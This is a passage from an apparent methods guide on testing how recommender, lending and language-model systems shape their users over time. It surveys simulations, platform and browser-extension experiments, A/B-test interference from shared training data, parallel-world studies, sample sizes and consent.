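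Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the algorithm and its users as linked systems, where each system's outputs change the other's internal state. In a simple example, a viewer's watch time depends on the quality of the video and on her attention span, which shrinks unless good videos restore it:

watch time = quality × attention span

next attention span = 0.5 × attention span + quality

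Suppose her attention span starts at 1, in arbitrary units. On the first day, she watches a video of quality 0.8 for twice as long as one of quality 0.4. If the app keeps showing her videos of the same quality, her attention span approaches twice that quality. She ends up watching for four times as long when the quality is 0.8 as when it is 0.4 (1.28 against 0.32), so a one-day test would understate the difference.

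### One cycle in order

A simulation needs simulated users, a response rule, an algorithm, a retraining schedule and a harm measure. The map of the loop shows which people and responses to include. For a news feed, one cycle could run as follows:

1. The algorithm predicts how much each user will like each story, using only information that the real system could observe.
2. It shows each user a short list. A few random stories can stand for what people find by themselves.
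3. Each user picks a story according to her true interests and its position on the list.
4. Reading changes the user. For example, a football story might raise her interest in football by 1%.
5. The simulation logs the clicks, and the algorithm retrains on the log if the schedule calls for it.
6. The simulation records the harm measure, and the next cycle begins.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the response rule. The list combines features of two open-source tools, RecSim (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) and T-RECS (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021). Both store users' true interests separately from the algorithm's estimates, so the algorithm can be wrong about people. RecSim can also hide a story's quality from users until they have read it, so it can simulate clickbait.

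The real algorithm is preferable to a stand-in, which may learn at a different speed, if the tester has access to it. She also has to decide how much user activity happens between retrainings. A step in T-RECS doesn't represent a fixed amount of time, so a harm that appears after 100 steps could take weeks or years to appear on a live platform.

### Simulated users of recommender systems

Google researchers built RecSim to test recommenders that plan ahead. In one experiment, the items range from "chocolate", which users engage with heavily at once, to "kale", which gets less engagement but tends to make users more satisfied. Satisfaction changes slowly and engagement is noisy, so a recommender has trouble learning kale's benefit. When the researchers made it recommend similar content for several rounds in a row, it did almost as well as if it could observe satisfaction directly.

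Another experiment shows how much the response rule matters. Ie and colleagues compared recommenders in two simulated worlds. In one, users' interests and the quality of the items had about equal influence on clicks, while in the other, interests mattered more. The click rates included these:

| Recommender | Interests and quality matter about equally | Interests matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.9% | 15.0% |
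| Best choice for the average user | 9.6% | 17.6% |
| Simple Q-learning, which estimates long-term value by trial and error | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| UCB1, which deliberately tries topics it knows little about | 9.8% | 25.2% |

Simple Q-learning performed worse than the average-user recommender in the first world and better in the second, so a tester who had simulated only one world could have chosen the wrong system.

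This version of RecSim simulated each user separately, so it couldn't show herding or anything else that spreads between people. Ie and colleagues also say they did not try to reproduce user behaviour with full fidelity and do not expect anyone to deploy what a recommender learns in their simulator.

T-RECS simulates many users at once and can include content creators who adapt to what gets clicks. Dean and colleagues point out that most simulators leave creators out and treat the available content as fixed. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 earlier simulations of recommenders and online information and found that 12 had been built independently, with little consistency in what they measured. Two studies of "filter bubbles" could therefore have conflicting results simply because they defined the term differently.

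To test their tool, the T-RECS team rebuilt a simulation that Chaney and colleagues had used to study whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. Ten new items arrived at each of 100 steps, and every user chose one item per step. The team paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, and measured how much their choices overlapped. If both have chosen ten items and five are the same, the overlap is 5 out of 15 distinct items, or 33%. The team compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true preferences, since people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

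Over 400 trials, users' choices became much more alike when the recommender retrained at every step than when it trained only once. But retraining may not explain the whole difference. The recommender that trained once did so after 50 steps of random recommendations and never recommended newer items, while the other began after 10 steps and could recommend everything.

The team worked from the published description without the original code, so the agreement between the two simulations makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the result. The agreement doesn't show that real people behave this way, because both simulations make the same assumptions about them.

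### Lending over many steps

Researchers have used simulations to study whether a lending rule that is fair today stays fair. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019), by Liu and colleagues, analysed a single round of feedback in which a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average, but one with a 60% chance loses 10. A bank that lowers its threshold to lend to more people in a disadvantaged group can therefore lower the group's average credit score.

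In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended this model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes their comparison of a bank that only maximised profit with one that also followed an "equal opportunity" rule, which requires it to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The second bank gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, but more of the group's credit was lost to defaults, and the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than under the first bank. Srinivasan notes that the group could count as better or worse off depending on whether one looks at loans or scores, which is a good reason to choose the harm measure before running the simulation.

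The other finding concerned the rule itself. Equal approval rates at every step did not add up to equal rates over the whole simulation. For example, suppose that these are the numbers of creditworthy applicants who got loans:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

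The bank passes a fairness test each year, but group 2 does much worse overall because most of its applicants came when loans were scarce, a disparity that a one-step analysis can't reveal.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) used a newer lending simulator in which the population reacts to the bank. It found that equal-opportunity rules left a fifth to a quarter of each group without a single loan, and that the disadvantaged group's access declined throughout. This could be consistent with the earlier result, since a group can receive more loans in total while many of its members get none. But the two simulators also assume different populations, and neither shows which is closer to real borrowers. The paper presents its simulator as a test-bed and does not claim a universal recipe for fairness.

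### Language models as simulated users

A language model can read a particular headline and respond to it in character, which a formula such as "interest rises by 1%" cannot do. Researchers have started using language models as simulated users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), for example, the simulated users browse pages of recommended films, games or books and see a longer description when they click on an item. The tester can change the recommendation algorithm while keeping the same users.

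Early results were somewhat encouraging. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which GPT-3, given people's demographic backgrounds, approximated the distribution of human opinions on political and social questions. Other researchers used language models to reproduce classic findings about human behaviour at low cost. But Morosini and colleagues also note a growing literature on how poorly such experiments can reflect real life.

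Reproducing a classic finding is weak evidence because the finding may be in the model's training data. A better test would use behaviour recorded after that data ends. It should also check whether the simulated users vary as much as real people do, since a herding test needs people who differ from one another.

Morosini and colleagues connected users simulated by a language model to X's real algorithm. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days after the 2024 US election, using 14 personas based on census data and a political survey. For each post, the language model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted anything, but their choices shaped what the algorithm showed them later.

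Within each persona, the researchers changed the age, gender or location that some accounts showed to X. They argue that errors in how the language model imitates people cancel out when accounts with the same persona are compared. If the model likes angry posts twice as often as a real person would, it does so whether the profile gives an age of 25 or 55.

This argument works for the effect of age on a user who behaves like the language model, but the effect on real people could be different. This is a serious concern because the effects of these profile details varied in size and direction between the study's personas. The personas were also fixed, so the study couldn't detect a loop that works by changing what people want. To detect one, a tester would need simulated users whose interests change, and evidence that those interests change as real people's do.

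### Partisan feedback and diverging models

Language models can also take the algorithm's place in a simulation. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if Democrats and Republicans preferred different AI models and each model learned from its own users. They measured how models respond to partisan feedback and used the measurements in an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals following simple rules.

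Their evidence that people sort themselves politically came from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. Of the participants, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred.

For the feedback experiments, the team took 500 survey questions on which the parties disagreed most and had a model write eight answers to each. Fifty synthetic users then judged the answers to each question. For one copy of the model, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other copy the shares were reversed. Each synthetic user preferred an answer with the most support in her party and rejected one with the least. The team fine-tuned each copy to make the preferred answers more likely, and tested both on 160 new questions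 with large partisan gaps. These are the shares of questions on which the two copies chose different answers:

| Model | Main experiment, average of five runs | Lighter training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

The lighter training made one pass over the data instead of two and adjusted the model a third as strongly at each step. The large difference in results suggests that a developer's training settings could matter as much as who its users are.

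Some of the disagreement between the copies may be chance, because the team did not train any pairs on the same mix of feedback for comparison. The direction of the differences is more convincing. In all five runs for each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats than the other copy's. If both directions were equally likely, this would happen once in 32 times for a given model. For Qwen, the effect also spread to political topics that the team had left out of the training, but this happened less consistently for the other two models.

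Pooling the feedback greatly reduced the divergence in a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model. The team replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions with no pooling, 16.9% with half the feedback pooled and 3.8% with all of it pooled. The team ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. With full pooling, the copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably due to chance. The disagreement under lighter training was about the same size and could also be mostly due to chance, although the models and settings were different.

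The agent-based model has 5,000 users and four AI models, each with a political position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tend to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then updates:

new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the model's current position, f is the average feedback from its users, η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ is the strength of a pull back towards the centre. In the standard version, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so a model moves outwards only if its users' average feedback is more than 1.2 times as far from the centre as the model is. If λ is increased to 0.05, the feedback must be more than twice as far from the centre.

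The range for η comes from the fine-tuning results. In the simulation, a 90/10 audience has an average position 0.32 from the centre, so two opposite audiences are 0.64 apart. Dividing the measured political gap between the two copies by 0.64 gives an η of about 0.02 for the lighter training and 0.04 to 0.07 for the stronger training.

The choice experiment gave a much less certain estimate of users' sensitivity to political fit. It recorded which models people chose, but not how different the models seemed to them. Depending on that difference and on which part of the experiment the team used, the sensitivity could be from about 1 to 4. The standard version uses 4, the top of this range.

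With these settings, small initial differences between the models grew as each model attracted a more partisan audience and learned from its feedback. When the team shuffled the feedback among users before the models learned from it, the divergence largely disappeared. Shuffling is a useful check for any simulated loop because it breaks only the link that supposedly causes the harm and leaves people's choices alone. Across the plausible settings, the models drifted apart only some of the time.

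Törnberg and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism, not a prediction. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and real users give more varied feedback than synthetic ones. For example, if 55% of Democrats favour one answer and 45% another, every synthetic Democrat still favours the first. The team also hasn't tested whether people would notice the differences this training produced and switch models because of them, which the feedback loop requires.

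### Matching history and forecasting wrongly

Suppose a news feed had 900 readers at the start of the year. When it offered them an equal mix of stories, 20% of their clicks went to sensational ones. By the end of the year, the share was 30%. One tester builds a simulation in which the feed changes people's tastes, so that every reader's share rises from 20% to 30%.

Another tester assumes that tastes never change. In her simulation, 300 keen readers give 40% of their clicks to sensational stories and the other 600 give 10%, so the average is 20% if everyone clicks equally often. During the year, 450 of the less keen readers leave, and the average among those who remain is 30%.

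Both simulations match the click history exactly, but they forecast different results from the operator's plan to stop promoting sensational stories. The first forecasts that the share will return to 20% if tastes can shift back as easily as they shifted before. The second forecasts that it will stay at 30% unless the lost readers return. The number of active readers would show which forecast to believe, because the first simulation still has 900 and the second has only 450.

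### Validating a simulation and recording its forecast

The first check is whether the simulation can reproduce a known pattern in real data. Lucherini and colleagues describe a study of Twitter sharing by Goel and colleagues, in which a simple model of contagion reproduced many of the patterns in a dataset of billions of events. In that data, popular content often spread through accounts with large followings instead of passing from person to person. Agreement with other simulations is weaker evidence. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, takes its assumptions from published studies and compares its results with earlier analyses, which may contain the same mistakes. For opioid scores, its researchers knew of no earlier work on long-term fairness to compare with.

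Next, the tester should predict a pattern that she didn't use to build or adjust the simulation. In the news example, she could fit the simulation to the clicks and then predict the number of readers. If the operator changed the ranking last May, she could instead use only data from before May and forecast the three months after the change. This test is harder and more relevant, because the planned release will also change the algorithm. If she adjusts the simulation after seeing the result, she needs new data for the next test.

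A simulation that passes both checks may still have the wrong rule for how people respond, so she should try several. *Equal Improvability* (2022) gives an example in which people whom a selection system rejects put effort into improving their scores. With the researchers' constants, the original formula for effort gives 4 units to someone 0.3 points below the threshold and 0.7 units to someone a full point below it. The researchers then changed the formula so that rejected people improved less, which reduced these amounts to 1.4 units and zero. With the new formula, three existing fairness rules made the groups more unequal in the long run, while the researchers' own rule made them more equal. The groups' starting scores may also have contributed to this result.

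Some conclusions still hold after such a change. Ie and colleagues describe a recommender that assumed users choose from a list in a particular way. It still did better than short-sighted recommenders when simulated users chose differently. For the news feed, the tester could run versions in which readers' tastes change, readers leave, or both, and versions in which readers get bored with sensational stories. She should use the same starting users and random seeds for every version so that differences in the results come from the rules.

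She should then report the whole range of outcomes. Suppose she tries 40 combinations of rules and settings that fit the history, and the harm measure exceeds its limit in six of them. She can't conclude that the chance of harm is 15%, because she chose the combinations herself and has no reason to think they are equally likely. But she can use these six cases to decide what to test next. If the simulated readers leave in all six, an experiment should measure whether real readers do.

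Finally, she should record the forecast before release. A usable forecast for the news feed might be that among people who used it in January, 22% to 27% of clicks on an equal mix of stories will go to sensational ones on 30 June, with 80% confidence. The confidence level is her own judgement, informed by the earlier checks. The record should include the version of the algorithm, the simulation code, the planned retraining schedule and a rule for counting people who have left. It should also include a simple rival forecast, such as no change from January, because a complicated simulation that can't beat it is of little use. If she deposits a dated copy with someone outside the team, nobody can revise the forecast unnoticed before a monitor scores it against live data.

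## Running experiments with people

The tester can check parts of her forecast before the release by running an experiment, which replaces the simulation's rules for how people respond with real people's responses. If she assigns people at random to different versions of an algorithm, the groups will be alike on average, so a later difference in the harm measure must come from the versions or from chance. Schmitt proves that randomised actions can identify short-term feedback, but whether an experiment detects slower effects depends on how much of the feedback loop it includes.

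| Design | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One pass in a laboratory | People's responses to a trained model | Retraining on those responses |
| Reordering a live feed | People's responses to a new ranking in daily life | Most of what the platform would learn from that ranking |
| Prompting users to act differently | A live algorithm's response to people | A comparison group that the change doesn't touch |
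| Ordinary A/B test | Users and models that affect each other | Separate learning, since each model also learns from the other group |
| A/B test with separate data | A loop for each model | The full amount of data, and influence between users |
| Parallel worlds | Several complete loops, each with its own population | Usually, the scale and variety of a real market |

### One pass through the loop

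*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

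Another 50 people then did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they judged each set before seeing the classifier's answer to it. These judgements were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, a large effect by the usual standards (0.84 standard deviations). The figure rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last, so a shorter experiment could have missed the change.

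The classifier amplified the bias because people's judgements were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct labels but changed 3% of them to "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave it random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it chose "sad" every time. Always giving the more common answer was the most accurate strategy, as it was for the model that labelled every woman a nurse.

The researchers also ran the chain with people in place of the classifier, and the last group's judgements hardly changed. The classifier may have had a larger effect because its answers were more biased than people's or because people trust AI more. To separate these explanations, the researchers switched the labels. People who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person shifted by 3.9 points, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI shifted by 2.5 points. Both shifts were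 smaller than the original 6.4 points, so the answers and the label both seem to matter.

A commercial system had a similar effect. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing such images and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

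Glickman and Sharot extrapolate their "snowball effect" from one turn of the loop, because nobody retrained the classifier on the last group's judgements. They also don't know how long the bias lasts. In another task, where people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they thought it had influenced them less. Asking users whether an algorithm has changed them is therefore not a reliable test.

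### Reordering results without the platform's help

Platforms rarely let outsiders change their algorithms. Researchers can run experiments without the platform's permission by using a browser extension, which rearranges the page on a consenting participant's computer after the platform has sent it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X for ten days with an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. This shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The result is good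 evidence that ranking can affect hostility, but ten days is too short to show whether the effect would grow, fade or level off.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a more general quantity in *Performative Power*. It measures how much a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

performative power = the largest average change in users' behaviour that any available change to the algorithm would cause

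Suppose the top search result gets 400 clicks in 1,000 searches. In another 1,000 searches, chosen at random, a browser extension swaps the top two results, and the same site gets 250 clicks. The swap reduces the site's clicks by 15 per 100 searches. The search engine could also make larger changes, such as moving the site to the second page, so 15 per 100 is a lower limit on its power over the site's traffic.

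Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran experiments of this kind in *An Engine Not a Camera*, using an extension that randomly rearranged search results in the background and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. Such measurements can help estimate the sensitivity needed for the retraining calculations, but they cover only users' first response to the new order. A few thousand participants generate too little data to affect a model that learns from millions of users, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the platform retrained on everyone's responses. Extensions also generally work only in desktop browsers, and people who install one for a study may differ from other users.

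### Experiments on the platforms' own feeds

With a platform's cooperation, researchers can reach more people for longer. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

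Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* that Facebook had changed the algorithm during the study. After the election it took emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw. Readers might therefore credit the ordinary algorithm with protection that the emergency version provided. Guess and colleagues replied that they had tested the feed as it operated at the time and had warned that results could differ under other conditions. Their reply defends the experiment, but the effect of the ordinary algorithm remains unknown.

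A later experiment, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), suggests another reason for caution. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made some political opinions more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after it was switched off.

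The experiment on Meta's platforms only switched the algorithm off, mostly for people who had presumably used it for years. Its result therefore doesn't rule out that the algorithm had already had a lasting effect on them. To find out what an algorithm does to new users, a tester has to switch it on for people who haven't used it.

Both experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If publishers write angrier headlines because the usual algorithm rewards them, people in both groups will see those headlines. The comparison then misses that part of the algorithm's effect.

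### Changing the readers to see what the ranking does

*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) reports an experiment that tried to change people's behavior and measured the effect on the ranking. Feed experiments do the reverse. Matias worked with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit community with over 14 million subscribers, who were worried about articles from frequently inaccurate news sites. His software randomly assigned each new discussion of such an article to one of three conditions. In the first, a message at the top of the comments encouraged readers to fact-check the article and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also suggested voting against unreliable articles. The third had no message, for comparison.

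Matias and the moderators feared that fact-checking would backfire because the algorithm might treat the extra comments as a sign of popularity and promote the article to more people. Matias registered this prediction before the study, which covered 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. Both messages made readers more likely to post links, but the planned test found no clear effect on the highest rank that articles reached.

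He then ran an exploratory analysis of 516 articles, whose positions the software had recorded every four minutes for seven hours. He adjusted for how many other articles in the ranking had received a message, since one article can fall only if others rise. In this analysis, the fact-checking message lowered articles by up to 25 places out of 300 on average, enough to push an article off the front page. The message that also suggested voting had no discernible effect on rank.

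The direction of the first effect is plausible because both messages lowered articles' vote scores, which Reddit has said its algorithm uses. But Matias chose this analysis after the planned one had failed. Asking for negative votes also didn't lower the ranking, which is odd given that it lowered scores. The difference between the two messages may be due to chance. Another experiment would have to confirm the drop in rank before a community relied on it. The study is stronger evidence that this kind of test is possible without access to a platform's code, and that experienced moderators can't be sure which way an algorithm will respond.

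### When two algorithms share training data

Companies usually compare algorithms with an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users. The comparison is valid only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group's outcomes. Such an effect, called interference, arises whenever both algorithms learn from everyone's data.

Suppose a news feed has an old ranker and a new one that promotes sensational stories a little more. Harmful stories would get 2% of clicks if everyone used the old ranker and 3% if everyone used the new one. Of that increase, 0.2 percentage points come directly from the new ranking rule. The other 0.8 arise because the new ranker's users click on more sensational stories, and the model learns from those clicks to recommend similar ones.

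In a test with half the users on each ranker, half of the training data comes from users of the new one. Both groups therefore get half of the second effect, or 0.4 points. The old ranker's figure is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4%, and the new ranker's is 2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.6%. The company measures an increase of 0.2 points, but a full release would raise the figure by 1 point.

Giving the new ranker to fewer people doesn't solve the problem:

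| Share of users on the new ranker | Harmful clicks, old ranker | Harmful clicks, new ranker | Harmful clicks, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.08% | 2.28% | 2.10% |
| 50% | 2.40% | 2.60% | 2.50% |
| 90% | 2.72% | 2.92% | 2.90% |

When 10% of users get the new ranker, the comparison group is almost unaffected, but the new ranker learns mostly from the old one's users, so the experiment hardly shows its long-term effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a real experiment that treated 10% of a platform's users. It notes that these users supplied only a small share of the training data and that any interference would make the measured effect too small. This makes the estimate cautious, which is useful, but in a safety test an underestimate is dangerous because it can hide harm.

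In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem "symbiosis bias". They looked for it on a recommender system with millions of users, where the company had promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries also watched more recent content if their viewing habits overlapped strongly with those of the treated countries. Shared training data would cause this pattern, although Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous. In their simulations, the worst tests with shared data exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

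Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose 60% of people like video A and 50% like video B. A "greedy" algorithm shows each video once and from then on always shows the one with the better record. If the first viewer of A dislikes it and the first viewer of B likes it, which happens 20% of the time, the algorithm on its own will show B forever. In an A/B test against an algorithm that sometimes tries other videos, the greedy one can learn from the other's data that A is better. It can then show only A, while the other algorithm still shows B from time to time and so gets fewer likes on average.

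Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that when the algorithms share data, the greedy algorithm wins the test on average, even though it would do worse if the company gave it to everyone. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the better one still wins. A test result is therefore most suspect when the apparent winner explores less than its rival. The proofs cover simple algorithms with a fixed set of options, so they show how a reversal can happen but not how often it does in practice.

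Companies already release software to a growing share of users, and Li and colleagues suggest tracking overall results as they do. If those results get worse as more people receive the apparent winner, the test probably picked the wrong version. The same figures can also indicate the true size of a harm. In the table, the gap between the groups stays at 0.2 points, but the rate for all users rises by 0.8 points as the new ranker's share grows from 10% to 90%. A news event during the rollout could cause a similar rise, so the rise is a warning sign but doesn't reliably measure the harm.

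### Ways to keep the data apart

The simplest remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. In the example, the test would then give the correct figures of 2% and 3% if each algorithm still had enough data. Brennan and colleagues warn that having less data can harm one algorithm more than the other. If the shortage added 0.1 percentage points to the old ranker's rate of harmful clicks and 0.5 to the new one's, the test would show a difference of 1.4 points instead of 1.

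Unequal groups make this worse, since the algorithm with fewer users learns from less data. To avoid this, the company could give the new ranker to 10% of users and compare them with another 10% who keep the old one, training each ranker only on data from its own group. The other 80% would also keep the old ranker but be left out of the comparison. This still requires separate datasets and models for every test, which is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once.

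A stricter version also divides the content, so each group sees only its own half of the videos. This design removed the most bias in the main simulations by Brennan and colleagues. But a recommender with half the videos may behave differently from one with all of them, and a popular video can't spread as widely as it would after release.

Randomising whole groups of similar users, such as countries or cities, keeps most of the relevant data together without discarding any. It also captures some of the influence that friends have on each other. The main cost is precision, because people in the same group tend to behave alike. The required sample grows by a factor of

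1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per group and ρ is the correlation between two users in the same group. With 1,000 users per group and a correlation of only 0.01, the test needs about 11 times as many users. The groups also leak, as the countries in the real experiment did.

Another option is to switch everyone back and forth between the algorithms, say every week. This keeps all the data but works badly for slow feedback loops. If the new ranker gives readers a taste for sensational stories, they will still have it the following week, and we would wrongly attribute it to the old ranker.

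Two further methods adjust how much each algorithm learns from the other's data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) weights each record according to its probability of arising under each algorithm. If the weights are accurate, each algorithm trains as if it had been running alone. Those probabilities are hard to estimate for a complicated system.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter for online advertising, where a record exists only if the system chose an ad and won the auction to show it. The filter keeps a record from the old model's users for the new model only if the new model would have ranked the same ad near the top and bid not much less than the old model did. Suppose the new model would have ranked the ad third out of 30 and bid $0.90 where the old one bid $1. A filter that allows a 5% difference in bids would drop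 the record. One that allows 15% would keep it, provided the limit on ranking permits third place.

In a live test at Dable, the advertising firm where the researchers work, filtering kept business results closer to those of a model free of interference than either full sharing or full separation did. The best limits depended on the setting, so another company would have to find its own. The filter targets disagreements about ads and bids, so a tester would need to check separately that it gives accurate results for a harm measure.

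For slow harms, the company can keep a holdout, a group of users who don't receive the change for months or years. But if the holdout's ranker trains on everyone's data, the comparison fails in the same way as before. In the example, with 95% of users on the new ranker, a 5% holdout would have 2.76% harmful clicks, compared with 2.96% for everyone else. The holdout therefore needs a model that learns only from holdout users. Freezing the old model is easier, but it will gradually go out of date, which could make the new one look safer than it is.

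### Parallel worlds

Even with perfect separation, a single run of each algorithm doesn't show how much the outcome depends on luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) solved this problem by running the same loop eight times. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

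In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world ranked them by popularity, with the most downloaded first. In both, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing the download counts. The inequality was greater in the second experiment, where popularity was more prominent.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The researchers averaged the difference in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. For example, if a song had 2%, 6% and 10% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 4, 8 and 4 points, and the average would be 5.3. This average was higher when people could see the counts than when they couldn't, and higher still when the songs were ranked by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was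 possible.

This kind of uncertainty doesn't shrink when the tester learns more about the songs or the listeners, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. A company that releases a ranking algorithm sees only one history, so if a harmful video becomes a hit, the company can't tell whether the algorithm would promote it every time or only one time in eight.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the original data and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If harmful content spreads the same way, a platform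 could weaken the loop by changing what it displays prominently, without changing anyone's tastes. But little is at stake in choosing a free song, and people might respond differently to political or medical content.

To compare two algorithms in this way, the tester needs several worlds for each. For a collective outcome, such as whether a harmful video becomes a hit, each world counts as one observation, however many people it contains. Suppose she runs each algorithm in four worlds, and every world with the new one has more harm than any world with the old one. If the algorithms were equally harmful, this would happen by chance one time in 70. With only two worlds each, it would happen one time in six, so even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence.

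Salganik and colleagues note that real markets have far more products than their experiment did, along with advertising and conversation between customers, and they expect social influence to be stronger there. Running parallel worlds on a live platform is hard because users have friends in other worlds and share links with them. Separate towns or schools could serve as worlds for some products, such as a local events app.

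### Duration, rare harms and consent

The experiment has to last for several turns of the loop. In the earlier video example with a sensitivity of 0.9, a test that stopped after three retrainings would miss most of the eventual rise in late-night viewing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation windows among the main limits of studies with real users, along with platform policies and scale. If the test can't run longer, the tester can at least plot the harm measure after each retraining. If the measure is still rising when the test ends, the final figure is not an estimate of the long-term effect.

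Interference also makes harms harder to detect. Under the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 clicks per group. If interference narrows that gap to 2.4% versus 2.6%, detecting it takes about 96,000. Both figures assume independent clicks, and the real numbers would be higher because each user clicks many times.

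Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. Suppose an algorithm raises the share of users who suffer a serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. Detecting that increase would take about 780,000 users per group. If the tester follows only 10,000 users and none of them is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. She should therefore report the largest harm the data can't rule out, not only that she found no significant difference.

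She could instead measure something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as searches for extreme diets rather than hospital admissions for eating disorders. She would need evidence that the searches predict admissions, and the algorithm may change whether they do. For example, if it starts recommending such diets unprompted, people may stop searching for them.

Large samples and long durations also expose more people to the possible harm. The tester can reduce the risk by testing a change that she expects to lower the harm, and by setting in advance a limit at which the experiment stops. Because early results are noisy, the stopping rule has to account for repeated checks, or it will often end a harmless test.

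Consent is harder to obtain when the harm spreads between people. In the browser-extension study, only the participants consented, although the experiment also affected people whose posts moved down the participants' feeds. Nobody can easily opt out of an experiment that randomises whole cities. For the Reddit study, a university ethics committee waived individual consent, so Matias also asked for the community's consent through its moderators. This gives the people affected some say, though moderators can't speak for all 14 million subscribers. Requiring individual consent can also bias the results, because people who agree to an experiment may respond differently from those who refuse.

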